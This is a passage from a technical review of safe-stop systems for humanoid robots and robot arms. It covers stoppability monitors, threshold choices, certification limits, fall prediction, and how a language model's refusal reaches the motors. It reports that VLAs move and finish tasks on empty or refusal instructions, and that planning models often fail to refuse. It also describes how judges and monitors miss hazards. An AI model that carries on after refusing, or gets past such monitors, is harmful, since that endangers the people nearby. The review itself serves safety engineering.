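5. The software finds out where the network makes its largest errors, records new runs of the task, and labels states more densely in the parts that resemble those errors. It then retrains the network and repeats the process.

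Step 2 requires simulation because a physical robot can't start in the middle of a grasp. It would have to repeat the task up to that point for every label, and some of the stops would damage it.

Each label records whether a single stop succeeded or failed, but the network can learn a probability from many labels. If it predicts success with probability q, its training loss is −log q when the stop succeeds and −log(1 − q) when it fails. For a group of similar states from which nine stops in ten succeed, the average loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9.

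This only works if successes and failures count equally. Sun and colleagues give the two classes different weights, because there are fewer failures to learn from. If failures counted three times as much, the best prediction for the same group would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The output would still rank states correctly by risk, but a developer could not read it as the chance of a successful stop without correcting for the weights.

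To find the errors in step 5, the software computes the loss on a fixed set of validation states and sets the cut-off at a high quantile of those losses. It samples the parts of a run where the loss exceeds the cut-off densely and the rest sparsely. The loss depends on how the stop turned out, so the software can calculate it only for states it has already labelled. Sun and colleagues do not explain how it identifies the difficult parts of a new run before labelling them.

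### How well the monitor detects unsafe states

In these results, a state is unsafe if the fallback policy fails from it. PRISM started with 3 simulated runs of the task and added 3 in each of 17 rounds. Sun and colleagues compared it with networks trained on evenly spaced states:

| Sampling | Runs of the task | Labelled states | Unsafe states detected | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
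| PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Even | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Even | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

With about the same number of labels, PRISM detected 87.9% of unsafe states, while sampling evenly detected 78.3%. But PRISM used 54 runs instead of 30, and that variety may explain most of the gain. When both methods used 54 runs, sampling evenly did slightly better than PRISM. After its first 30 runs, PRISM detected only 73.5%, though it had fewer labels then (4,332). In another test, labelling states three times as densely raised detection only from 82.5% to 84.6%.

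PRISM therefore reduces the number of labels needed, by about 42% in the comparison with 54 runs each. This helps if simulating the stops is what limits the developer. If the bottleneck is recording runs on a physical robot, the developer may as well label every run densely.

The monitor's detection rate stayed at about 88% when Sun and colleagues varied the damping in the simulated robot's joints and the motor gains, which set how strongly the motors correct errors. It fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when they increased the ground friction. The robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, which absorbs some of its motion. On a floor with more grip, the feet stay put and the body tips over them, a kind of fall that was missing from the training data.

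Higher friction also made more stops fail, raising the share of unsafe states from 30.5% to 36.8%. Together, these changes make the monitor's "safe" classifications much less reliable. Of the states it classified as safe, about 5% were unsafe under normal friction and about 14% under high friction. A developer could train with a wider range of friction, but a robot that walks from a polished floor onto a rubber mat will also need a way to detect the change.

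Sun and colleagues then trained monitors on recordings from a physical G1 and tested them on five new runs. The PRISM monitor detected 94.1% of unsafe states but classified only 70.0% of safe ones correctly, with false alarms for the rest. Evenly sampling the same number of training runs gave 93.3% and 77.3%, which is arguably better, but it needed 6,820 labels instead of 4,099.

For the real-robot figures, Sun and colleagues took states from the physical robot, replayed them in the simulator, and ran the fallback policy there to obtain the labels. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator about real starting states, not how often physical stops succeeded. If the simulator models the factory floor's friction incorrectly, the labels and the monitor could both be wrong in the same way, and the score would not reveal it. The sample is also small, because it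 comes from five runs and neighbouring states in a run are nearly identical.

### Choosing the threshold

The monitor outputs a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a state counts as unsafe. Sun and colleagues tested six thresholds in simulation. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying their detection rates to 1,000 states, 300 of them unsafe, which is roughly the proportion in their task.

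| Threshold | Unsafe states detected | Safe states recognised | Missed unsafe states | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% | 2 | 266 |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% | 5 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% | 11 | 82 |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% | 18 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% | 33 | 22 |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% | 55 | 8 |

As the threshold falls, each additional unsafe state caught brings more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.57 to 0.55 catches about 23 more unsafe states and adds 14 false alarms. Lowering it from 0.49 to 0.47 catches about 3 more and adds 116. This last step is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe state is at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true if the robot could fall on someone, but the robot would also stop in more than a third of safe states and get little work done.

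Raising the threshold in this table makes the monitor less cautious. The paper's definition implies the opposite, because it counts a state as safe if its stoppability is at least the threshold. The score in the table is therefore probably a danger score, which is high when the stop is likely to fail. A plot of the monitor's output in the same paper also uses positive values for unsafe states.

A developer who overlooked this could make a serious mistake. Suppose the danger score is 1 minus the stoppability, and the developer sets the monitor to intervene when stoppability falls below 0.47. This is the same as intervening when the danger score rises above 0.53, so the monitor would miss about 6% of unsafe states instead of 0.6%. (The paper's text also gives the highest detection rate as 99.73%, whereas its table gives 99.38%.)

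The scores are hard to interpret as probabilities. Sun and colleagues report that repeated stops from the same state nearly always ended the same way, so the true probabilities should mostly be close to 0 or 1. Yet about 37% of safe states had scores between 0.47 and 0.57. A small shift in the scores, perhaps from a new floor or a worn joint, could therefore change the monitor's prediction for many states.

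### What to do when the monitor predicts failure

Sun and colleagues propose that the monitor trigger the fallback policy whenever the predicted stoppability drops below the threshold. This makes sense if stoppability declines gradually. With a threshold of 0.9, a stop that begins at 0.89 will probably still succeed. But if stoppability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few steps, the monitor will trigger the stop just after it has become likely to fail.

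The monitor should therefore check the state that the next action will lead to, as a Latent Safety Filter does. This is not enough for a robot that has to reach over a conveyor, because the unsafe states are part of its task. In that task, the monitor's score rose to dangerous levels as the robot picked up and put down the object. If the reason for stopping allows a short delay, it may be best to let the robot withdraw its arms first. Sun and colleagues suggest training another policy to bring the robot back to a state from which it can stop. They have not yet connected the monitor to the software that switches policies, so none of these options has been tested.

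### The object in the robot's hands

The robot in these experiments carries an object for much of the task, but the labels did not depend on what happened to the object. A stop in which the robot dropped the object and then stood up straight would count as a success.

This makes one of the monitor's results look less reassuring. Its confidence was highest while the robot was walking from the cart to the other area, holding the object. Bringing both arms to a default posture then could spill or drop a load, and Sun and colleagues do not report what happened to the object. Ding and colleagues, whose G1 carried a cube about 2.5 centimetres wide, list the uncertain state of the workpiece after an interruption as a limitation.

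A developer could correct this without changing the rest of PRISM. The simulator would label a stop as successful only if the object also ended up at rest on a surface or still firmly in the gripper. The monitor would need information about the grip, such as finger positions or forces, to predict this. The share of unsafe states would probably rise, and some of the increase would come from the walking phase that now looks safest.

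### Whether 99% detection satisfies SIL 2

In functional safety, engineers grade protective systems by how reliably they work when needed. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can detect more than 99% of unsafe states at a cautious threshold and that this meets SIL 2.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list two limits for each level. A SIL 2 part that is rarely used may fail at most once in 100 uses, and one in continuous operation at most once in a million hours. Missing 0.62% of unsafe states would be within the limit for rarely used parts.

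However, that limit applies to the whole safety function, which here is bringing the robot safely to a standstill. Detecting that a stop would fail does not prevent the failure, so if someone presses the button at a random moment in the task, the fallback policy fails about 28% of the time, however accurate the monitor is. The monitor could lower this failure rate only by keeping the robot out of unsafe states, and Sun and colleagues did not test that use.

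A monitor that checks the robot continuously also needs an hourly limit rather than the limit for rarely used parts. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the SIL 2 range for railways as one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours, and notes that the 80 to 99% accuracy typical of AI models falls short of such rates. Suppose the monitor has to catch one unsafe state an hour. Missing 0.62% of them means 0.0062 misses an hour, about 6,000 times the upper limit. Many misses would be harmless because nobody would need to stop the robot at that moment, but to meet the limit, no more than about one miss in 6,000 could be dangerous.

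Functional-safety engineers also measure different things. Ding and colleagues explain the main quantities using a conventional emergency stop from Siemens, in which two switches cut the power:

- **Probability of dangerous failure per hour:** the whole chain, from button to switches, has a rate of about 7 in a billion.
- **Diagnostic coverage:** the system detects at least 99% of the dangerous faults in its own components, such as a switch that has stuck.
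- **Common-cause failure:** engineers check whether a single event could disable both of the redundant channels.

The monitor's 99% refers to detecting dangerous positions of a working robot, whereas the similar figure for diagnostic coverage refers to detecting faults in the safety equipment. A failed joint sensor could give the monitor and the fallback policy wrong data at the same time, which is the kind of common cause that engineers look for.

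Software adds a further difficulty because it does not wear out at random the way a switch does. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), engineers therefore justify a SIL for software by how rigorously they developed it, instead of by a measured rate of random failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models a learned sign detector's misses as random to calculate how often an emergency braking system would fail, but notes that in the worst case the detector is consistently wrong. The PRISM monitor, for example, misses more often on high-friction floors, so a robot that works on such a floor all day would face the higher miss rate at every stop. Checking the monitor's answer repeatedly would not help much if it makes the same mistake each time.

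Testing alone could hardly show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million hours without one, or around 340 years for a single robot. The test conditions would also have to be representative. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets can seldom meet this requirement, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a camera might see.

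Three of the Siemens engineers who worked on PRISM were more cautious in a paper five months later, with Ding as lead author. They write that a learned stoppability monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure rates and diagnostic coverage that certification requires. They could use established methods to evaluate the sensors and the safety controller around their G1, but not the balancing policy that carries out the stop.

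### Two estimators and a damped fall

A monitor is more useful if the robot has an alternative when a stop is unlikely to work. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system that provides one. It trains a policy to stop the robot and two networks to judge whether the stop is feasible.

One network learns from how the policy's stops turned out, as the PRISM monitor does, and the other learns a reach-avoid value from the robot's physical state. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks predict that it will succeed. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement without holding a position, so the robot sinks to the ground more slowly than if it went limp.

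Requiring both networks to approve a stop reduces the number of failed attempts, but the size of the reduction depends on how similar the networks' errors are. Suppose each network wrongly approves 5% of the states from which the stop would fail. If their errors are independent, both approve only 0.25% of these states, but if they always make the same mistakes, both approve 5%. Requiring both approvals also causes more unnecessary falls. If each network wrongly rejects 5% of the states from which the stop would work, the robot could deliberately fall in up to 10% of them. For a humanoid beside a person, or one carrying a pot of soup, an unnecessary fall may be worse than a risky attempt to stay standing.

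The stop policy and the two networks do not depend on what the robot was doing beforehand, and Safe-Stop reports that they work across varied tasks without retraining. PRISM's monitor, in contrast, learns from the states that occur in one task. Task independence is useful for a robot with many jobs, but it makes a held object harder to account for. A good stop with a full glass in the hand differs from one with an empty hand, so the networks would need information about what the robot is carrying.

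### When the robot is going to fall anyway

Some falls become unavoidable before anyone asks for a stop, for example when the robot trips. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict such falls and a separate policy to reduce the damage. The task policy keeps control until the predictor detects a fall, and then the protective policy takes over.

The predictor was trained on tens of thousands of simulated runs in which a G1 fell after being pushed or tripped, after its feet slipped, or because of added sensor noise and delays. The first two-thirds of each run was labelled safe and the last moments before impact were labelled falling. The training data left out the middle because it is hard to say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall. With the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, the predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds and misclassified 0.06% of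 stable states. Labelling the middle as safe instead of leaving it out shortened the warning to 0.18 seconds and raised false alarms to 0.35%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% could be too high. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so if false alarms were spread evenly, the robot would drop to the ground about every 33 seconds. False alarms are probably much rarer in ordinary walking, because all the simulated runs included disturbances and ended in a fall. The physical robot had none when Meng and colleagues pushed it gently, but a developer should measure the rate over many hours of normal work.

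The protective policy learned by reinforcement learning, with penalties for impact forces and for overloading the joints. The penalty for hitting the head or hands was 1,000 times as large as for the shins or shoulders. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, Meng and colleagues compared it with three simpler responses:

| Response | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Falls that hit the head or hands |
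|---|---|---|---|
| Keep walking | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues' method reduces contact force by 59% compared with damping, which Safe-Stop uses. The 68.3% reduction they highlight is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. On a physical G1, the peak impulse, a measure of how hard the robot hits the ground, was 22.1% lower than with damping. In simulation it was 18% lower, so the larger reductions in force may not fully carry over to real falls.

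SafeFall could replace damping as the last resort in a system like Safe-Stop. Its protective policy worked with a different walking style without further training, although its predictor had to be retrained. SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, so falls on stairs remain an unsolved problem.

However, its training goal is to protect the robot. Nothing in the reward discourages landing on a person, and the policy learned to turn the hands upwards to keep them off the floor, which would probably fling away anything they were holding. Setting down a glass takes several seconds, so a warning of 0.41 seconds is far too short. The robot has to put the glass down while it can still stand, so the decision to stop has to come well before the fall predictor reacts.

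## Making a refusal trigger the safe stop

A language model's decision to stop a robot comes out as text, but motors respond only to movement commands, so other software has to convert the refusal into those commands. Without that software, the refusal is only logged and the arm keeps moving.

In a common arrangement, a language model plans the task and passes short instructions to a VLA, which moves the arm. If the language model refuses halfway through and sends nothing further, the VLA may keep working on its last instruction. The language model might also send a blank instruction, or the software might forward "I can't help with that" as an instruction. In either case, the arm's behavior depends on how the VLA handles input that names no task.

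### What a VLA does without a task

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six trained VLAs in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove. When the instruction was empty, all six moved the arm in every one of 200 runs. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, depending on the model. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of runs, but its gripper touched the stove in 99%.

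The training data probably explain this. Every example pairs an instruction with a demonstration of a task, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the model never sees an example of waiting. Jang and colleagues gave further instructions to two of the six models, both versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. When asked for a different task from the usual one for that scene, the models did it in 92% and 96% of runs, so they were using the instruction to choose a task. When asked for something impossible, such as eating the cream cheese, they never held still and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

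A refusal sentence forwarded to such a model would therefore probably make the arm move. Even a blank instruction may not reach the model blank, because one widely used software library replaces an empty instruction to GR00T with "Perform the task." All of these runs began with the arm at rest, so they don't show what happens if the instruction goes blank while the arm is carrying a glass. The VLA might well finish the job, because instructions often lose their influence once the arm nears an object.

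### Attempts to keep the arm still

The simplest safeguard is an interlock that blocks the VLA's commands whenever the instruction is empty. It would have prevented all 188 tasks that the model π0.5 completed in 200 runs with an empty instruction. But the same model completed 180 tasks when the instruction was "do something" and 173 when it was "xxx". The interlock would not have blocked these, nor would it block commands when a refusal sentence is forwarded to the VLA.

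Jang and colleagues tried three other remedies. They counted the arm as still only if it stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting point, touched nothing and completed nothing.

The first was to put the words "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This never kept the arm still on any of the six models, even when those words were the whole instruction. Three models completed more unwanted tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success rate on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

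The second was a gate that has the VLA generate two chunks of actions at the start of a run, one for the real instruction and one for an empty instruction. If the chunks differ by no more than the model's usual random variation, the instruction has made no difference and the gate holds the arm still. On five models, the gate held the arm in 96 to 100% of runs without a task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of ordinary instructions. On π0.5, however, it let through 34% of the "xxx" runs and blocked 22% of ordinary instructions.

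A gate of this kind would not help much with a refusal. A forbidden instruction changes the VLA's actions just as a permitted one does, so the gate would let the instruction through. The gate also checks only once, before the arm moves, and its hold command opens the gripper. That is harmless when the gripper is empty, but if an engineer reused the command halfway through a task, the robot would drop the glass.

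The third remedy was fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the training instructions with blanks, vague sentences or random letters, and set the target action to holding still. They trained three models this way, differing only in random seed. In 1,800 runs where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", the models never completed a task and hardly ever touched anything. However, small movements added up. One model kept the arm within 5 centimetres in at least 87.5% of runs for every kind of input, while another did so in as few as 1%. The models had learned to recognise a missing instruction, but not when to refuse. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three moved every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of runs.

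### Clear instructions with harmful results

Most refusals concern an instruction that the robot understands and could carry out. HazardArena, a benchmark from Chen and colleagues, tests this case with pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement. For example, the task in one scene is to insert an object into a harmless slot, and in the other it is to insert a fork into a power strip. A robot that completes the first task but not the second has probably recognised the danger, whereas one that completes neither may just be clumsy.

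Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. On a physical Franka arm, with harmless stand-ins such as a disconnected power strip, the figures were 46.0% and 39.6%.

They then tried two defences. One was an external safety layer. A separate vision-language model, the judge, receives the instruction and a camera image and outputs "allow" or "refuse". After a refusal, the software replaces the VLA's actions with a hold. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, the judge caught 77% of dangerous scenes and wrongly refused 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard, but also refused a third of the safe scenes in the fire category. It caught none of the hazards to property, and in one case allowed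 the robot to throw away valuables because it assessed this as harmless.

These figures cover only the judge's answers, but a safe stop also depends on how the robot responds. Here too, the hold command can open the gripper. Chen and colleagues apply the judge's decision mainly before harm is imminent, because intervening later can be physically unstable. A robot carrying a full glass needs a fallback policy for that later stage.

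The other defence was to train on equal numbers of safe-task demonstrations and refusal demonstrations, which end with the robot returning to a resting pose. In simulation, this cut π0's completion of dangerous tasks from 33% to 4% without reducing its success on safe ones. On the physical arm, completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. This weakness did not appear on the physical arm, where dangerous handovers fell from 82% to zero.

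These are strong results for refusing at the start, but they provide little evidence about stopping later. Liu and colleagues found that a policy that refuses at the start can still finish the task or drop the object when it takes over midway.

### Three ways to connect a refusal to the fallback policy

A developer can have the planning model send a refusal signal, train the VLA itself to refuse, or add a separate judge.

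| Source of the refusal | Message | Delay | If the judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | "Refused", with the reason and the forbidden outcome | Wait for its next look at the scene, plus its thinking time | A miss lets the task continue. A false refusal causes a needless put-down. |
| The VLA itself | None, because its next actions are the refusal | The rest of the current chunk | The VLA completes the task, and nothing else in the system detects this. |
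| Separate judge | "Allow" or "refuse", with a risk score | Wait for the next query, plus its thinking time | As for the planning model, though the planning model may still refuse. |

The planning model should send its signal as a separate message that only the switching software reads, so that it can never reach the VLA as an instruction. Besides the command to stop, the fallback policy needs a description of the forbidden outcome, so that it can exclude that outcome from its target, and the reason for stopping, because the right end state depends on that reason.

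Messages can also get lost, so it is safer for the planning model to keep renewing its permission and for the fallback policy to take over when the permission runs out. A crashed program or a broken connection then stops the robot as well. But the permission has to last longer than the model takes to answer, or the robot will keep stopping for no reason.

The main weakness of this design is that planning models often fail to refuse once they control a robot, as Sun, Leet and their co-authors found.

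**Building the refusal into the VLA** is the fastest design. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight actions at a time, so at 20 commands per second a refusal can begin within 0.4 seconds. But the VLA doesn't report the refusal, so the rest of the system may counteract it. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model that supervises a VLA on household tasks. After about eight seconds without progress, the supervisor reviews the situation and may give the VLA a more specific instruction. If the VLA were holding still because it had refused, the supervisor could treat the refusal as a stall and give an instruction that makes the VLA continue. A VLA that learns to refuse therefore needs an extra output that reports the refusal.

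A separate judge can be slow to respond to a hazard. Chen and colleagues query theirs about every 20 control steps, and their largest model took 3.0 seconds to answer on average. At 20 commands per second, if a hazard appears just after one image, the next image comes a second later and the answer 3 seconds after that. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels a metre in those 4 seconds. With their seven-billion-parameter model, which answered in 1.7 seconds, the arm would travel about 67 centimetres.

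A faster judge would help, and so would changing the task. The developer can require the arm to wait before any step it cannot undo, such as tilting the glass, until the judge has approved a new image. This adds a few seconds per pour. Waiting for the model at every step would take much longer. In Shen and colleagues' simulated tests, waiting for the supervisor took 87% of the running time.

Frequent queries also create more chances for a false refusal. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being a false refusal, a task with 30 queries would be interrupted about 26% of the time. These interruptions are tolerable if the fallback policy puts the glass down gently, but much less tolerable if it drops the glass.

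A separate judge and a VLA trained to refuse work well together because they seem to miss different hazards. Chen and colleagues' judge caught no hazards to property, but after refusal training the physical arm discarded valuables in none of its trials, down from 41%. The developer still needs the explicit signal, because neither the judge nor the VLA specifies what the fallback policy should avoid. An engineer can also train the judge to choose the safe action itself, as Pandya and colleagues do.

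### Failure detectors as a second trigger

A judge that looks at the scene every second or so may miss a glass that begins to slip between two images. Failure detectors are much faster. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the VLA's internal activity, the numbers it computes while choosing an action. A small network turns these numbers into a score that rises as failure becomes more likely. The detector adds less than a millisecond per prediction, and training it only requires labeling each run as a success or a failure.

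SAFE sets its alarm threshold from successful runs. If the developer accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the threshold keeps to this limit on average, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. It does not limit how many failures are missed. In simulated tasks absent from training, the better version of SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing.

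For a safe stop, the timing of the alarm matters more than this ranking. SAFE could raise the alarm early in a run in the simulated tests, but in two examples from a physical Franka arm, it raised the alarm only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports predicting failure from OpenVLA's internal activity before an estimated point of no return, which is closer to what a safe stop requires.

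Detectors can also give too many alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, partly covered the camera image and trained a detector to recognise the moments before a failure. It ranked those moments above others 97% of the time, but on unaltered images it gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, because the robot failed in 43% of those runs, but a robot that put its glass down at every warning would make little progress on its task. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering it, the ranking score fell to 69%. SAFE-type detectors can also give late warnings or none when the robot's surroundings or instructions differ from those used for calibration, according to *SAFECAST* (2026).

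A correct alarm helps only if the robot can then do something useful. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) returned a simulator to many points in each failed run and tried different responses. One was a fixed script that freezes the arm, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, and then retracts. Of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT, 14 contained a point from which the policy would probably have succeeded by carrying on. When the script was also an option, the number rose to 34. In other settings, the script made success less likely. The script puts the object down without checking for a surface under it, and the study counted completed tasks rather than how often the object landed safely.

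Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and starting again saves time. Even if a detector recognised every failure at once, needless resets would take more time than early stops saved if false alarms occurred in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. They measured the tradeoff in time, so a developer worried about broken glass or injuries could accept more false alarms. The calculation does not apply to a refused task, because carrying on is no longer an option.

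Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, connected a similar detector to a fallback. When the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold set at 90% or higher, the arm retraces its recent path and the VLA tries again. Each run allows a limited number of retreats. In long simulated tasks, this reduced failures by 19 to 48%. The retreat replays the gripper commands in reverse, so the gripper opens where it originally closed. This could return a glass to its shelf, but the arm only comes back to roughly the same place, and nothing confirms that the glass is on the shelf before the gripper opens.

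A failure detector cannot replace a judge, because it predicts whether the robot will fail at its task, and an arm that accurately pours water over a live power strip is succeeding at its task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in its own detector, which can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction. A robot needs both kinds of trigger. The message should state which one fired, because the robot may resume its task after securing a slipping glass but must not resume it after a refusal.

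### One refusal from start to finish

Suppose the wrist camera shows the power strip just as the glass passes the edge of the shelf, and the judge takes 1.7 seconds to refuse. At 25 centimetres per second, the arm carries the glass another 42 centimetres in that time. Slowing gently enough to avoid a spill takes another half second and 6 centimetres. The glass is now almost half a metre from the shelf, and returning it takes about 6 seconds, including 3.5 seconds to put it down from just outside the shelf.

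| State | What the arm does | Check before the next state | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Carries the glass towards the box | The judge allows the task | Go to "braking" |
| Braking | Drops the rest of the chunk, slows down and holds the glass upright | The shelf is clear, and the monitor predicts a successful put-down | Keep holding, sound an alarm and check again |
| Returning | Carries the glass back over the shelf | Nobody is reaching in, the grip is firm and the images are current | Move out of the shelf if there is time, then hold |
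| Lowering | Moves down at less than 5 cm per second | The glass touches the shelf at the expected height, upright and at least 5 cm from the edge | Lift the glass slightly and hold |
| Releasing | Opens the gripper slowly | The shelf carries the full weight and the glass stays upright | Close the gripper and hold |
| Withdrawing | Moves 10 cm clear of the glass | Glass and arm stay still for 2 seconds | Stay still and call a person |
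| Stopped | Switches off its motors | A person resets the robot | Stay off |

The refusal has to stay in force until a person resets the robot, so the switching software should ignore everything the task policy sends once the arm starts braking. If the software checked the task with the judge again while the glass was over the shelf, the judge might detect no danger and allow it.

The later checks concern the put-down, which can become unsafe after it has begun. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats whether the robot may move and whether a fallback is feasible as separate questions. In its example, a robot carrying a mug can set it down only if there is a suitable surface and a clear way to reach it. The survey also warns that a single fault can defeat both safeguards. If water splashes on the wrist camera, for instance, the judge, the monitor and the fallback policy may all rely on the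 same bad image. A force sensor in the wrist would independently show whether the shelf is supporting the glass.

An old image can be as dangerous as a bad one, because a frozen picture of an empty shelf won't show a child's hand that has since reached in. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the camera images fit the arm's recent movements, and starts a limited stopping procedure if the images are out of date. When its researchers replayed frozen images to the robot, the procedure started in time in every trial. In the glass example, stale images should lead to a hold, because the robot can no longer see where to put the glass. Shen and colleagues apply a similar rule to grasping, requiring their supervisor to check a new wrist-camera image before it closes the gripper. Opening the gripper to release an object calls for at least as much care.

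### Why a person's stop comes first

A person, the fallback policy and the task policy may all try to control the arm at once, so the developer has to decide which takes priority. A human emergency stop should override the fallback policy, which should override the task policy. The fallback policy should also have a time limit, after which the arm holds still and calls for help.

The person should come first partly because people can see things the robot can't. Someone standing beside the arm may notice a cable caught around the glass, or a toddler behind the counter. The stop button should therefore act on the motors without passing through the neural networks. Chen and colleagues took the same precaution in their physical trials, where a supervisor always had an emergency stop within reach.

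Another reason is that fallback policies often fail. Shen and colleagues examined 25 cases in which their supervisor took control of the arm after a failed step. The step eventually succeeded in nine cases, remained unfinished in 14 and had an unclear result in two. Finishing a task, as the supervisor was trying to do, may be harder than putting an object down, but a fallback policy that fails this often should not be able to prevent a person from stopping it.

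The rule also closes a loophole. If a robot may delay a stop for as long as it needs to "finish safely", almost any movement can count as part of finishing. If the target is badly specified, the robot could even complete the task it refused. With a time limit and a stop button that always works, such a mistake can last only a few seconds.

Pouring out a glass takes about two seconds, so even a limit of a few seconds may be too long and cannot replace the ban on the forbidden outcome. At every step, the switching software should check whether the arm is moving towards that outcome, for example by tilting the glass near the power strip, and hold the arm still if so.

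The limit should count the time the arm spends moving. In the earlier specification, the arm has 10 seconds to set the glass down, and waiting for the shelf to clear doesn't count. Excluding the wait is reasonable because a motionless arm can hardly complete the task, but the wait needs its own limit, after which the robot calls a person. Shen and colleagues base the length of a takeover on how long the skill usually takes, and end it early if progress stops or the object falls. If the arm is already moving a securely held object to its destination, it can get one short extension with a fixed maximum. The same extension would suit a put-down that needs one more second.

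Under this rule, some stops will end worse than if the robot had been left alone. If the time limit interrupts a slow but sound attempt to put down a full glass, the robot will be left holding it until someone comes. An emergency stop can do more damage, because a gripper that doesn't lock will drop the glass. People will sometimes press the emergency stop needlessly, because someone who has just told a robot to stop and sees it start moving again may reasonably think it is disobeying. The robot could reduce that risk by announcing that it is putting the glass down.

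Developers can reduce the drawbacks further by giving people both an ordinary stop that starts the fallback policy and an emergency stop that overrides it. They can also fit a locking gripper. A walking humanoid would fall without power, so its emergency stop should run a short, fixed routine that lowers the robot to the ground before cutting the power, even if this breaks the glass.

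## Training a language-model guardrail that recovers as well as refuses

A judge that outputs only "allow" or "refuse" leaves the robot's next movement to other software. Pandya and colleagues trained a language model, ReGuard, to predict whether an AI agent's proposed action will lead to harm and, if so, to substitute a different action.

They argue that harm depends on what follows an action, which a guardrail that only classifies text can't measure. "Steer straight" is a harmless sentence, but it is the wrong answer when a moving car is 10 metres from an obstacle. Blocking the sentence doesn't help, because the car keeps moving. Predicting further ahead isn't enough either. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that estimates risks building up over many steps, but the guardrail can only hold or block the action.

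### Using a written description as the state

In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past two round obstacles. Every half second, the model receives a paragraph giving the car's heading and its distances from the goal, the obstacles and the edges of the track. It answers with a letter for right, straight or left, and software turns the letter into a steering command. The car always travels at 10 metres per second and cannot brake, so the model cannot keep it safe by doing nothing.

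ReGuard uses the language model's encoding of this text as its state, much as a Latent Safety Filter uses an encoding of camera images. The encoding can cover a history of descriptions and actions, but on this track a single paragraph is enough because it contains everything that affects where the car can go next.

The simulator computes the margin to failure from outcomes, so nobody has to label sentences as safe or unsafe. For the car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge. In a second test, with a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the cost of the cart.

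### One value for the monitor and the fallback

From these margins ReGuard learns a single safety value, Q(z, a), where z is the encoded description and a is an action. The monitor and the fallback policy both come from it:

- **Monitor:** allow the proposed action a if Q(z, a) > 0.
- **Fallback policy:** otherwise, take the action with the highest Q(z, a).

Suppose Q is −2 for straight, 3 for left and −6 for right. If the agent proposes driving straight, ReGuard steers left instead. If the agent proposes steering left, ReGuard doesn't intervene.

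A language model already gives a score, called a logit, to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so that these scores became Q-values. They used the discounted safety equation and, for driving, added a target margin for reaching the end of the track.

When the answer is a whole sentence, only the finished sentence affects the car. The answer's last token therefore gets the new margin, and the earlier tokens get the old one.

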